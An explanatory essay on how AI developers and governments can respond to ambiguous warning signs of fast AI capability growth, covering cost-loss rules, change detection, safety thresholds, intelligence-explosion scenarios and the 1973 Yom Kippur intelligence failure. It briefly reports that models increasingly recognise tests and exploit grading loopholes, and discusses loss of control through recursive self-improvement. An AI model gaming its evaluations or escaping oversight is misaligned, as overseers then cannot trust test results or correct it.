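# Responding to ambiguous warning signs of rapid AI capability gains

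## What a warning indicator is and why response takes time

AI developers and governments watch for signs that AI systems are gaining dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or automating AI research. These signs often appear well before anyone can be sure what they mean. Developers and governments can either act on weak evidence, taking measures that may prove unnecessary, or wait for stronger evidence while the ability keeps growing.

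In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Its safety policy calls for stronger precautions at a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version, in which the company conceded that it might plausibly be past that threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and other internal data, and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned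 towards thinking they had not. Nearly four months after mid-July, people with unusually good data still could not determine whether the models had crossed it.

A warning indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that would be more likely if the feared development were under way. Choosing it in advance keeps people from picking whichever number suits what they already believed. A sign that appears just as often when nothing is wrong is useless as a warning. For example, Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code to its products per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. One would expect this increase if AI were speeding up research, but also if AI merely wrote long-winded code. Kwa (2026), of METR, assumed that the new code was as good and as compact as the old, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.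 Others at METR disagree with him.

Warning time is the time between the first usable signal and the danger's arrival. A false alarm means acting when the danger was not coming, and a miss means failing to act when it was. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. The second *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

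### Detection, decision and activation

Response lag is the time needed to detect a signal, decide on it and bring a safety measure into force.

Response starts with detection, which can take longer than people expect. Benchmark results lag because, as Zinner points out, the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time the trend appears. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Reporting adds further delay. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the August document covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier.

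Then someone has to decide whether to act. A school superintendent who sees a snow forecast in the evening could wait until dawn for a better one before closing schools, but parents would then have only an hour to find childcare. In a company, the delay depends partly on how many people must agree. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the chief executive, the board and an oversight trust, among others, a say over big capability advances. Requiring more approvals makes a rash decision less likely, but it also makes it harder to decide quickly.

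Activation is the time between deciding on a measure and being protected by it. A flu vaccine, for example, takes about two weeks to work after the injection. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic said in October 2024 it would set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, and confirmed in spring 2025 that it had built both. A measure that has been adopted may also not actually be in force. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlighted a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for chemical and biological weapons content.

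A measure is ready in time only if the response lag is shorter than the warning time. Suppose a dangerous ability is twelve months away at the current pace of AI progress, and a company needs two months to notice the trend, one to decide and six to build the protection. Its response takes nine months, so it finishes three months early. If the pace of AI progress doubles, the ability arrives in six months, and the same nine-month response finishes three months late.

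### Why the signals are ambiguous

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their models. Once models solve nearly all of the tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and a stronger model scores about the same as its predecessor. Anthropic's clearest evaluations were saturated by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident" than before that it was under its threshold. Harder tests only partly solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the grading, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

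Data are also scarce. A leading developer releases only a few major models a year, and each adds one data point. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an early hint that time horizons were growing faster rested on six data points. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers can partly make up for the scarce data by comparing several measures. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four capability metrics, then checked which better predicted results it had held back. Three of the four metrics gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

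Even a clear break from the trend can have two different explanations. Suppose an index of capability normally rises 12 points a year, and a new model lands 6 points above the trend line. A single change may have lifted the score, in which case the old pace will resume, or the pace may have doubled six months ago. Both explanations fit the new score equally well. After another six months, the gap will still be 6 points if the jump was a one-off, but 12 if the pace has doubled. Waiting to find out uses up six months of warning time. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts a similar objection by the philosopher Toby Ord to a later METR finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Ord argued that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that after allowing for this, the test scores imply a pace only about 1.4 times the old one.

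People outside the company may not see the newest points on the chart. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Two more, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a single step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, which one could argue for from public models alone.

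### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which AI abilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what protections it will put in place. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has said stronger safety measures are needed. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. One of Anthropic's thresholds that year was the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. Google also uses alert thresholds, meant to give notice before a model reaches the dangerous level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues,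 2025) notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. When tests cannot show which side of a threshold a model is on, a developer may choose precautionary activation, which means putting the safety measures into force because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Several companies did this in 2025 over biological weapons.

In principle, a framework shortens the decision stage because the company has already agreed what to do if a test comes out badly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends publishing such if-then commitments while they are still rough and fixing them in use, because mature research on AI risk could take decades. But a company that can improve a threshold can also change it to avoid meeting it. The Next Web reported that in 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold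 for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A revision like that may correct a threshold that would have caused false alarms, or it may postpone an inconvenient finding, and outsiders have little means of telling which.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human help. Current systems do part of this. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. But METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly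 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic warned in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. In the company's scenario, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, people would by then have moved into checking and oversight, and the pace of development would depend almost entirely on available computing power.

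That loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen within months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, explains how. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but a company can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. These build better systems, and the effective workforce grows again. The main reason for doubt is that improvements get harder to find and some tasks are hard to automate. The loop speeds up only if each generation adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires, so AI could in principle improve itself without causing an explosion. GovAI thinks preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome these obstacles. OpenAI wrote in its first safety framework, in 2023, that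 such a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

### Who sees what, and when

| Who | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the developer | Scores of unreleased models, training measurements, how much work colleagues hand to AI | As results come in |
| Invited evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Often weeks or months later |
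| Governments | Published research, and what companies volunteer or the law obliges them to report | Often months later |
| The public | Released models, redacted reports, company filings | Usually last, without much of the evidence |

Evaluators' access varies widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish,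 an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his statement in full.

Governments have had trouble keeping up even with published results. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced an extra update to their report after only nine months. Leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had meanwhile risen from about 5% to about 25%. The public judges progress largely by products, which can also make progress look slower than it is. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed users in August 2025, many commentators concluded that AI was slowing down, and the White House adviser David Sacks spoke of a possible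 "best case scenario". Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that the model was exactly on the existing time-horizon trend.

### Why some measures take days and others years

Restricting release is among the quickest measures, because the developer only has to keep a model on its own servers or limit who may use it. But this does not protect against faster AI research, which depends on the models a company uses internally. Anthropic held back Model 2 but, as Axios noted, did not slow development broadly.

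Securing model weights takes far longer. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A company can reduce the number of staff with access in days, but keeping out the best-resourced state hackers, or a dishonest insider, means hiring specialists and rebuilding the systems everyone works on, which probably takes many months or years. Anthropic's plans include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems.

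Engineers can halt a training run within hours, but a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. The CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, discussed Anthropic's June 2026 statement that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. An effective slowdown would probably require an agreement between companies or countries, and each party would want to check that the others were keeping to it. Negotiating an agreement with such checks may take years, which is why GovAI wants governments to develop the verification tools in advance.

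Emergency plans for an AI-driven cyberattack, a disease outbreak or a loss of control can take effect within hours if officials have already written and rehearsed them, but writing one during the emergency takes much longer. Developers can likewise shut down a dangerous experiment faster if they have built the ability to do so in advance, as GovAI recommends. Building this ability early has a downside even if the alarm proves false, but a much smaller one than shutting down the work, and it removes most of the time needed to activate the response.

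## How to decide when an uncertain signal justifies action

Weather forecasters have long dealt with a similar problem. A council that hears of possible ice tonight can pay to grit its roads, but it wastes the money if the night stays mild. If it does nothing and the roads freeze, it pays far more for the accidents. The usual tool for such choices is the cost-loss model, which compares the cost of protection with the expected harm without it. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922. The model needs some changes to apply to AI, because measures against AI risks rarely prevent all of the harm and can take months to work.

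### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of a protective measure, L the harm if the danger arrives and nobody has acted, and p the probability that the danger is real. Let e be the share of the harm that the measure averts. Someone who does nothing can expect to lose pL on average. Someone who acts pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, which is the harm that gets past the measure. Acting is cheaper when

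C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

*On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) uses the same rule and splits the loss into a part that protection can prevent and a part it cannot.

Suppose a measure costs 10, the harm would be 100, and the measure would avert half of it (e = 0.5). The threshold for acting is then 10/50, so a one-in-five chance of danger is enough to justify the measure. A measure with the same cost that averted only a tenth of the harm would at best break even, because it would save only 10 even if the danger were certain. Delay also lowers e. For example, better security averts very little harm if it takes effect after someone has stolen the model.

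### How strong the signal has to be

The rule needs a value for p, and a signal alone does not provide one. It also matters how likely the danger was before anyone saw the signal, which is the prior probability, π. The strength of the signal is its likelihood ratio (LR), meaning how often it appears when the danger is real divided by how often it appears when it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by LR. Combining this with the cost-loss rule gives

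LR > [(1 − π)/π] × C/(eL − C).

With a prior of 5% and the costs above, the right-hand side is 19 × 0.25, or 4.75. A signal that appears in 60% of real cases and 10% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 6, which exceeds 4.75, so it justifies action. One can check this by imagining 1,000 similar situations. The danger is real in 50 of them, and 30 of those show the signal. Of the other 950, 95 also show it. The danger is therefore real in 30 of the 125 cases that show the signal, so p is about 0.24.

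If the signal instead appears in 20% of cases with no real danger, false alarms rise to 190, p falls to about 0.14, and acting is no longer justified, even though the signal catches real danger just as often as before. The earlier signal, which did justify acting, is still wrong about three times in four. A developer who follows the rule correctly will therefore act mostly on false alarms, so a run of them does not show that the policy was bad.

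Two weak signals together can justify an action that neither would justify alone. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3 and they are independent, the combined ratio is 9, which raises a probability of 0.05 to about 0.32. But AI signals are often not independent. One large training run can raise a model's scores on ten benchmarks, and multiplying the ten likelihood ratios would then count the same evidence ten times.

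Existing methods for detecting faster AI progress have difficulty reaching the threshold for action. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and tests whether this method can detect a sudden acceleration in simulated data. When the simulation contained no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. A 38% false-alarm rate limits the likelihood ratio to about 2.6, even if the method catches every real acceleration. With a 5% prior, that ratio gives a p of about 0.12, which is too low to justify the measure in the example. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which takes far fewer resources than a full response, so weaker evidence can justify it.

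### How early the trigger must be

If a capability doubles every d months and a response takes τ months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(τ/d) before the response is ready. To be ready in time, the response must start when the capability is at or below 2^(−τ/d) of the dangerous level. The table shows this threshold for a six-month response.

| Doubling time (d) | Doublings during the lag | Latest trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
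|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.9 | 55% |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 | 31% |
| 1.8 months | 3.3 | 10% |

The middle row uses the doubling time that METR reported for time horizons in November 2026, and the last row assumes that pace doubles again. If the danger began at a time horizon of 200 hours, the developer would have to start responding at 110, 63 or 20 hours respectively. At 20 hours the model might look harmless, and it would be hard to persuade anyone to pay for protection against a model ten times as capable.

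A trigger comes too late if it assumes a longer doubling time than the current one. Suppose a developer needs six months to put protections in place and expects capability to double every seven months, so it sets its trigger at 55% of the dangerous level. If the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, capability will reach the dangerous level about three months before the protections are ready.

Estimates of the doubling time can be very uncertain just after it changes. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. One of its measures, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. For a six-month lag, the trigger would be 25% of the dangerous level using the central estimate, but could range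 from 9% to 44% across the interval. A cautious developer would set the trigger at 9% and accept more false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argued in February that progress would level off once the gains from reasoning models ran out. If it had, triggers set by the formula would have gone off too early. Instead, time horizons grew faster over the following months.

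Other assumptions are that someone knows the dangerous level, that doubling is meaningful on the scale used, and that measurements are up to date. If the latest score is two months old, those two months belong in τ. Capability also rises in steps, because developers test individual models. With a new model every three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model just below a 31% trigger could be followed by one at about 56%, leaving only three months for a six-month response. Adding the release interval to the lag solves this problem but lowers the trigger to 18%.

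A company that releases a model every two months and needs six months to respond does not necessarily fall further behind, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Existing safeguards may already cover the new model, or the company can postpone deployment until the response is ready. The size of each advance matters as well as its frequency. Responses can also overlap. If the company starts a new six-month response with every release, it finishes one every two months and stays three releases behind, though that lag may itself be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki worry about a company that repeatedly deploys significant changes before it can assess or contain them.

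### Detecting a change of pace

Part of the response lag is the time it takes to detect a change, which depends partly on how many false alarms people will accept. Statisticians study this trade-off in sequential detection, where data arrive one at a time, something may change at an unknown moment, and the aim is to notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) describes a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each new observation's score is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the observation fits the feared change better than the old situation and negative if it fits worse. The method adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Without the resets, a long quiet period would build up a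 large negative total, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

Suppose each new model normally gains 2 points on a capability index over the one before, and would gain 4 if the pace had doubled. Individual gains vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2 points. The score for each release then works out as the gain minus 3, divided by 2. With the threshold at 3, six releases might go as follows:

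| Release | Gain in points | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6 | +1.5 | 3.5 (alarm) |

No single release in the table is decisive. The second gained 5 points, which would happen fairly often at the old pace, and the third looked like a return to normal.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. Setting h to the natural logarithm of γ is enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains. The average delay is then roughly h divided by the average score per observation after the change. In the example that score is 0.5, so allowing one false alarm every 20 releases gives a delay of about 6 releases, and allowing one every 100 gives about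 9. If a developer releases a model every two months, those delays are about 12 and 18 months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow about tenfold in the first 12.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, Gary Lorden framed the problem in 1971 as keeping the worst-case average delay as short as possible for a given rate of false alarms. CUSUM is optimal by that standard, so no other procedure can shorten that delay at the same false alarm rate. The remaining way to detect a change sooner is to get more information from each observation. If better tests halved the standard deviation in the example to 1 point, each release would provide four times as much information, and the delay would fall from 6 releases to about 1.5. Testing unreleased and partly trained models would also help, although several versions of the same model are not independent observations.

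Real detectors do worse than the theory allows. Itkin applied the theory to language models that start making things up in the middle of an answer. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught and missed more than two-thirds of all cases, mainly because its scores used only a fraction of the information in the data.

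For AI progress, Ho and colleagues detected a simulated doubling of the pace within two to three months when the data were moderately noisy. That is much faster than in the CUSUM example, but they accepted far more false alarms and could draw on many companies' models. Noise made the biggest difference. Detection took about four times as long at their highest noise level as at their lowest, whereas it mattered little whether the pace had doubled or gone up eightfold. They called their method ad hoc and suggested that sequential testing could improve it. On real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, which fell short of their cut-off of 2 for reporting an acceleration.

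All of these methods compare new data with an earlier pace of progress, which analysts must choose as a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns against updating that baseline continually. If analysts redraw the trend line with every release, a steady acceleration makes the line steeper, so no model is ever far above it, and they might never see a break even though progress had become several times faster.

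### The case for waiting

Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma when governments face it. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to gather, so governments that act early may choose a measure badly and those that wait may act too late. In cost-loss terms, either mistake lowers e, the measure's effectiveness. Evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity is already fairly solid, but evidence on risks from future abilities consists largely of models, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments.

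An argument for waiting is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. For the signal that gave p = 0.24, acting at once costs 22 on average and never acting costs 24. The developer could instead wait two months for a second, independent signal of the same quality, and act only if it appears. There is a 22% chance that it will, so average spending on protection falls from 10 to 2.2. The developer also loses an average of 9.6 from cases where the danger is real but the second signal fails to appear, and 7.2 from harm that the measure fails to prevent. The total is 19, so waiting is better than acting at once.

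This calculation assumes that the measure works just as well two months later. If the delay reduces the share of harm averted from 50% to 20%, the cost of waiting rises to 23.3, and acting at once is better. The two options are equally good when the delayed measure averts about 29%. The decision to wait therefore depends on how informative the next piece of evidence would be and how much protection is lost in the meantime. Needing more data is a good reason to wait only if the data will arrive in time and could change the decision.

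Hasty rules also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list several in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the think tank RAND. Compliance costs favour large companies over startups, restrictions can hinder defensive uses of AI, and nobody can measure how much research the rules deter. A rule that regulators cannot enforce may be worse still, because careful companies bear the cost of complying while careless ones ignore the rule. Rules are also hard to repeal once officials and companies have organised themselves around them.

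False alarms also reduce credibility. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* treats the fable as a cost-loss problem. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, responding costs $60 and can save $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is more than 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings could then be false. But real villagers stop coming after too many false alarms. In a simple model where people comply more often when the threshold for a warning is higher, the best threshold is about 58% if protection is cheap compared with the loss. This is close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings.

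The effect also occurs outside weather forecasting. In 1973, for example, earlier false alarms made Israel slower to respond. But 58% is not a good general rule, because it assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. For rare events and an audience with little patience, Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold often saved less than 5%. Credibility also matters less for measures that a company can take by itself, such as tightening its own security, because it has to convince only its staff and board. A government that wants ten companies to pause needs all ten to believe it.

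### The case for acting early

Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Option value therefore favours delaying the release, because a company that holds the weights back for three months can still publish them later. The same argument supports waiting before imposing a permanent rule.

Another reason to start early is that some responses take years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need so much legislative and administrative work that a government that waits for mass job losses will not have them when workers need them. On security, they would respond when a model first shows a dangerous ability rather than wait until it goes on sale. They think being caught unprepared by such an ability would be far worse than building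 the capacity to test for it earlier than necessary.

However, the argument from severe harm can justify too much. If L is a million and the measure still costs 10, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and almost any signal justifies almost any measure. Sarma and colleagues make this point about AI safety spending, where one can defend every additional expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe. One reply is that a very large L also magnifies the harm from a measure that backfires. A pause by one careful company might hand the lead to a less careful one and make a catastrophe more likely. In that case e is negative, and no value of L makes the pause worthwhile. When the stakes are very high, the decision therefore often depends more on whether the measure would work than on how likely the danger is.

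### Staged and reversible measures

Besides responding fully or not at all, a developer can prepare, which lets it wait for better evidence without losing as much protection. In the case where waiting two months reduced the share of harm averted to 20%, acting at once cost 22 and waiting cost 23.3. If the developer spends 2 on preparation, such as hiring security staff and drafting the new access rules, and this keeps the share at 50% when the second signal comes, the expected cost is the original 19 plus 2, or 21, which is lower than either alternative.

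Being able to reverse a measure also lowers the probability of danger needed to justify acting. Suppose the full response costs 10 over a year if the danger is real, but only 4 if it is not, because the developer can recognise a false alarm after three months and lift the measure. The threshold then falls from 0.20 to about 0.09, so the weaker signal from before, at 0.14, is now enough to act on.

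These savings depend on someone lifting the measure. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes reviewing controls on a fixed cycle, such as quarterly or half-yearly, and classifying uses of AI partly by whether errors can be reversed. With capability doubling every 3.6 months, a half-yearly review looks too slow. If a signal arrived just after one review, reviewers would not consider it until the next, six months later, when capability would have more than tripled.

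Xavier would also have stricter controls start automatically when certain warning signs appear. Sarma and colleagues are wary of this because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their meaning when the time comes. They prefer thresholds that trigger a reassessment, such as AI being able to complete software projects of several weeks by itself. This avoids serious mistakes but adds decision time back into the response lag. A sensible compromise is to make minor, reversible steps automatic, such as extra testing or delaying a release, and use the time gained to decide on more disruptive ones.

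### When nobody knows the probability or the harm

One objection to this approach is that it needs numbers nobody has, and for p this is largely right. The cost-loss rule is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this condition and avoids applying the rule directly to its own forecasts. Weather forecasters can at least correct their errors. Zhu and colleagues explain that if an event happens only 40% of the time when half of the simulations predict it, forecasters can issue a forecast of 40%.

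Nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines that could not distinguish experts' forecasts from other people's. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores does not guarantee skill at predicting when AGI will arrive. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that calibration from before a change may no longer hold after it, so if the pace of progress changes, the probabilities are least reliable just after the alarm.

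An error in the estimated probability does damage only if it leads to the wrong action. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which studies how to combine conflicting estimates, gives the example of a 30% chance that an AI system's answer is faulty. Sending the answer for review is worthwhile if a review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. If the true chance were 60%, review would be worthwhile in both cases, so only the second decision would change. People who disagree about the probability can therefore often agree on what to do, provided the measure costs little enough compared with the loss it would prevent.

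The harm L depends partly on whose losses count. If a company would bear only 40 of the 100 units of harm, its bar is 0.50, while society's is 0.20. A p of 0.24 then justifies the measure for society but not for the company, even if both agree on all the evidence. This is a reason to publish probabilities rather than just a yes or no, so that others can apply their own bar. In Zhu and colleagues' weather data, virtually all users looking five or more days ahead did better with a set of forecasts that gave probabilities than with a single, more detailed forecast.

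Engineers who do not know L exactly can sometimes still tell which cost is much larger. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) stresses that its threshold for closing a bridge depends on the assumed costs and would differ between regions. But a collapse usually costs far more than traffic delays, so the paper's method issues warnings while the risk of collapse is still fairly low.

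One can use ranges to test how much uncertainty about the probability of harm (p) and its size (L) affects the decision. Suppose people's estimates run from 5% to 30% for p and from 50 to 1,000 for L, and everyone agrees that a measure would avert half the harm. The measure is then worth up to 1.25 on the lowest estimates and up to 150 on the highest. Everyone should accept it if it costs 1 and reject it if it costs 200. If it costs between 1.25 and 150, the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows, and many of the important measures probably fall in that range.

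Planning under deep uncertainty is meant for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. Planners look for a plan that does tolerably well in many futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one, and they decide in advance what would make them change the plan. The OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030, which Xavier uses, range from a plateau to an acceleration and deliberately have no probabilities attached. Sarma and colleagues compare this approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend starting with investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.

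One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the future that actually happens. In this example, preparation alone costs 2 and prevents 35% of a harm of 100, while the full measure costs 10 and prevents 50%.

| Choice | Total cost if no danger comes | Total cost if it does | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
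| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Prepare only | 2 | 67 | 7 |
| Full measure | 10 | 60 | 10 |

Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret. Calculating this requires a value for L but not for p. If the harm were 1,000, preparing alone could leave a regret of 142, and the full measure would be the better choice. The result also depends on which futures planners include. Adding an extreme catastrophe can shift the choice towards drastic measures, as a very large L does in the cost-loss rule.

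## Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2022: warning of a surprise attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and the country had come to a standstill. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai desert while Syrian troops advanced on the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in the Six-Day War of 1967. The Israeli army recovered and ended the war with forces near Damascus and west of the canal, but more than 2,000 of its soldiers had died.

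### Two days needed, ten hours available

Most of Israel's military strength came from reservists, who live as civilians until the army calls them up. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) explains that Israeli planners expected Egypt's preparations to give them 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough to mobilise the reserves and move them to the border. The head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he could always warn it in time for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone.

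The decisive warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who spied for Israel. He met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London on 5 October. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts the next morning almost hour by hour.

| Time on 6 October | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 03:50 | An aide wakes Prime Minister Golda Meir with the Mossad's warning | 10 hours |
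| 04:30 | Zeira notifies the army that war will begin at 18:00 | 9½ hours |
| 08:05 | Meir meets her defence minister and the army chief to decide on mobilisation | 6 hours |
| About 10:00 | The call-up begins | 4 hours |
| 12:00 | The full cabinet meets | 2 hours |
| About 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack | None |

Even the final warning gave a time for the attack that was four hours too late. According to the commission, this error further disrupted the deployment of regular troops, particularly along the canal. When the sirens sounded, ministers at the noon meeting were still arguing about what to do if only Egypt opened fire.

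### The Concept

Israeli intelligence had seen most of the preparations but discounted them because of a theory its officers called the Concept. Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its own airfields, and Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. Egypt still lacked the aircraft, so the officers expected neither country to attack.

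An intelligence assessment of 2 October, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, shows this reasoning. It begins with information that Syria was expected to launch a major attack to take the Golan Heights, and describes the Syrian preparations in detail. It then dismisses the danger on the grounds that the Syrians knew they were too weak to succeed alone, especially in the air. Analysts used the second half of the Concept to dismiss the Syrian evidence and the first half to dismiss the Egyptian evidence.

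The Concept was right about Egypt's weakness. Copple notes that Egyptian planners also thought their air force would suffer unacceptable losses if it attacked Israel's airfields, so they planned a more limited war. Marwan reported that the army would cross the canal and take a strip about 10 kilometres wide, then decide whether to go further. Gawrych writes in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that President Anwar Sadat wanted a political success without a military victory. Egypt did not need to defeat the Israeli air force first to achieve that. Zeira, meanwhile, was watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign that Egypt did not intend to carry out.

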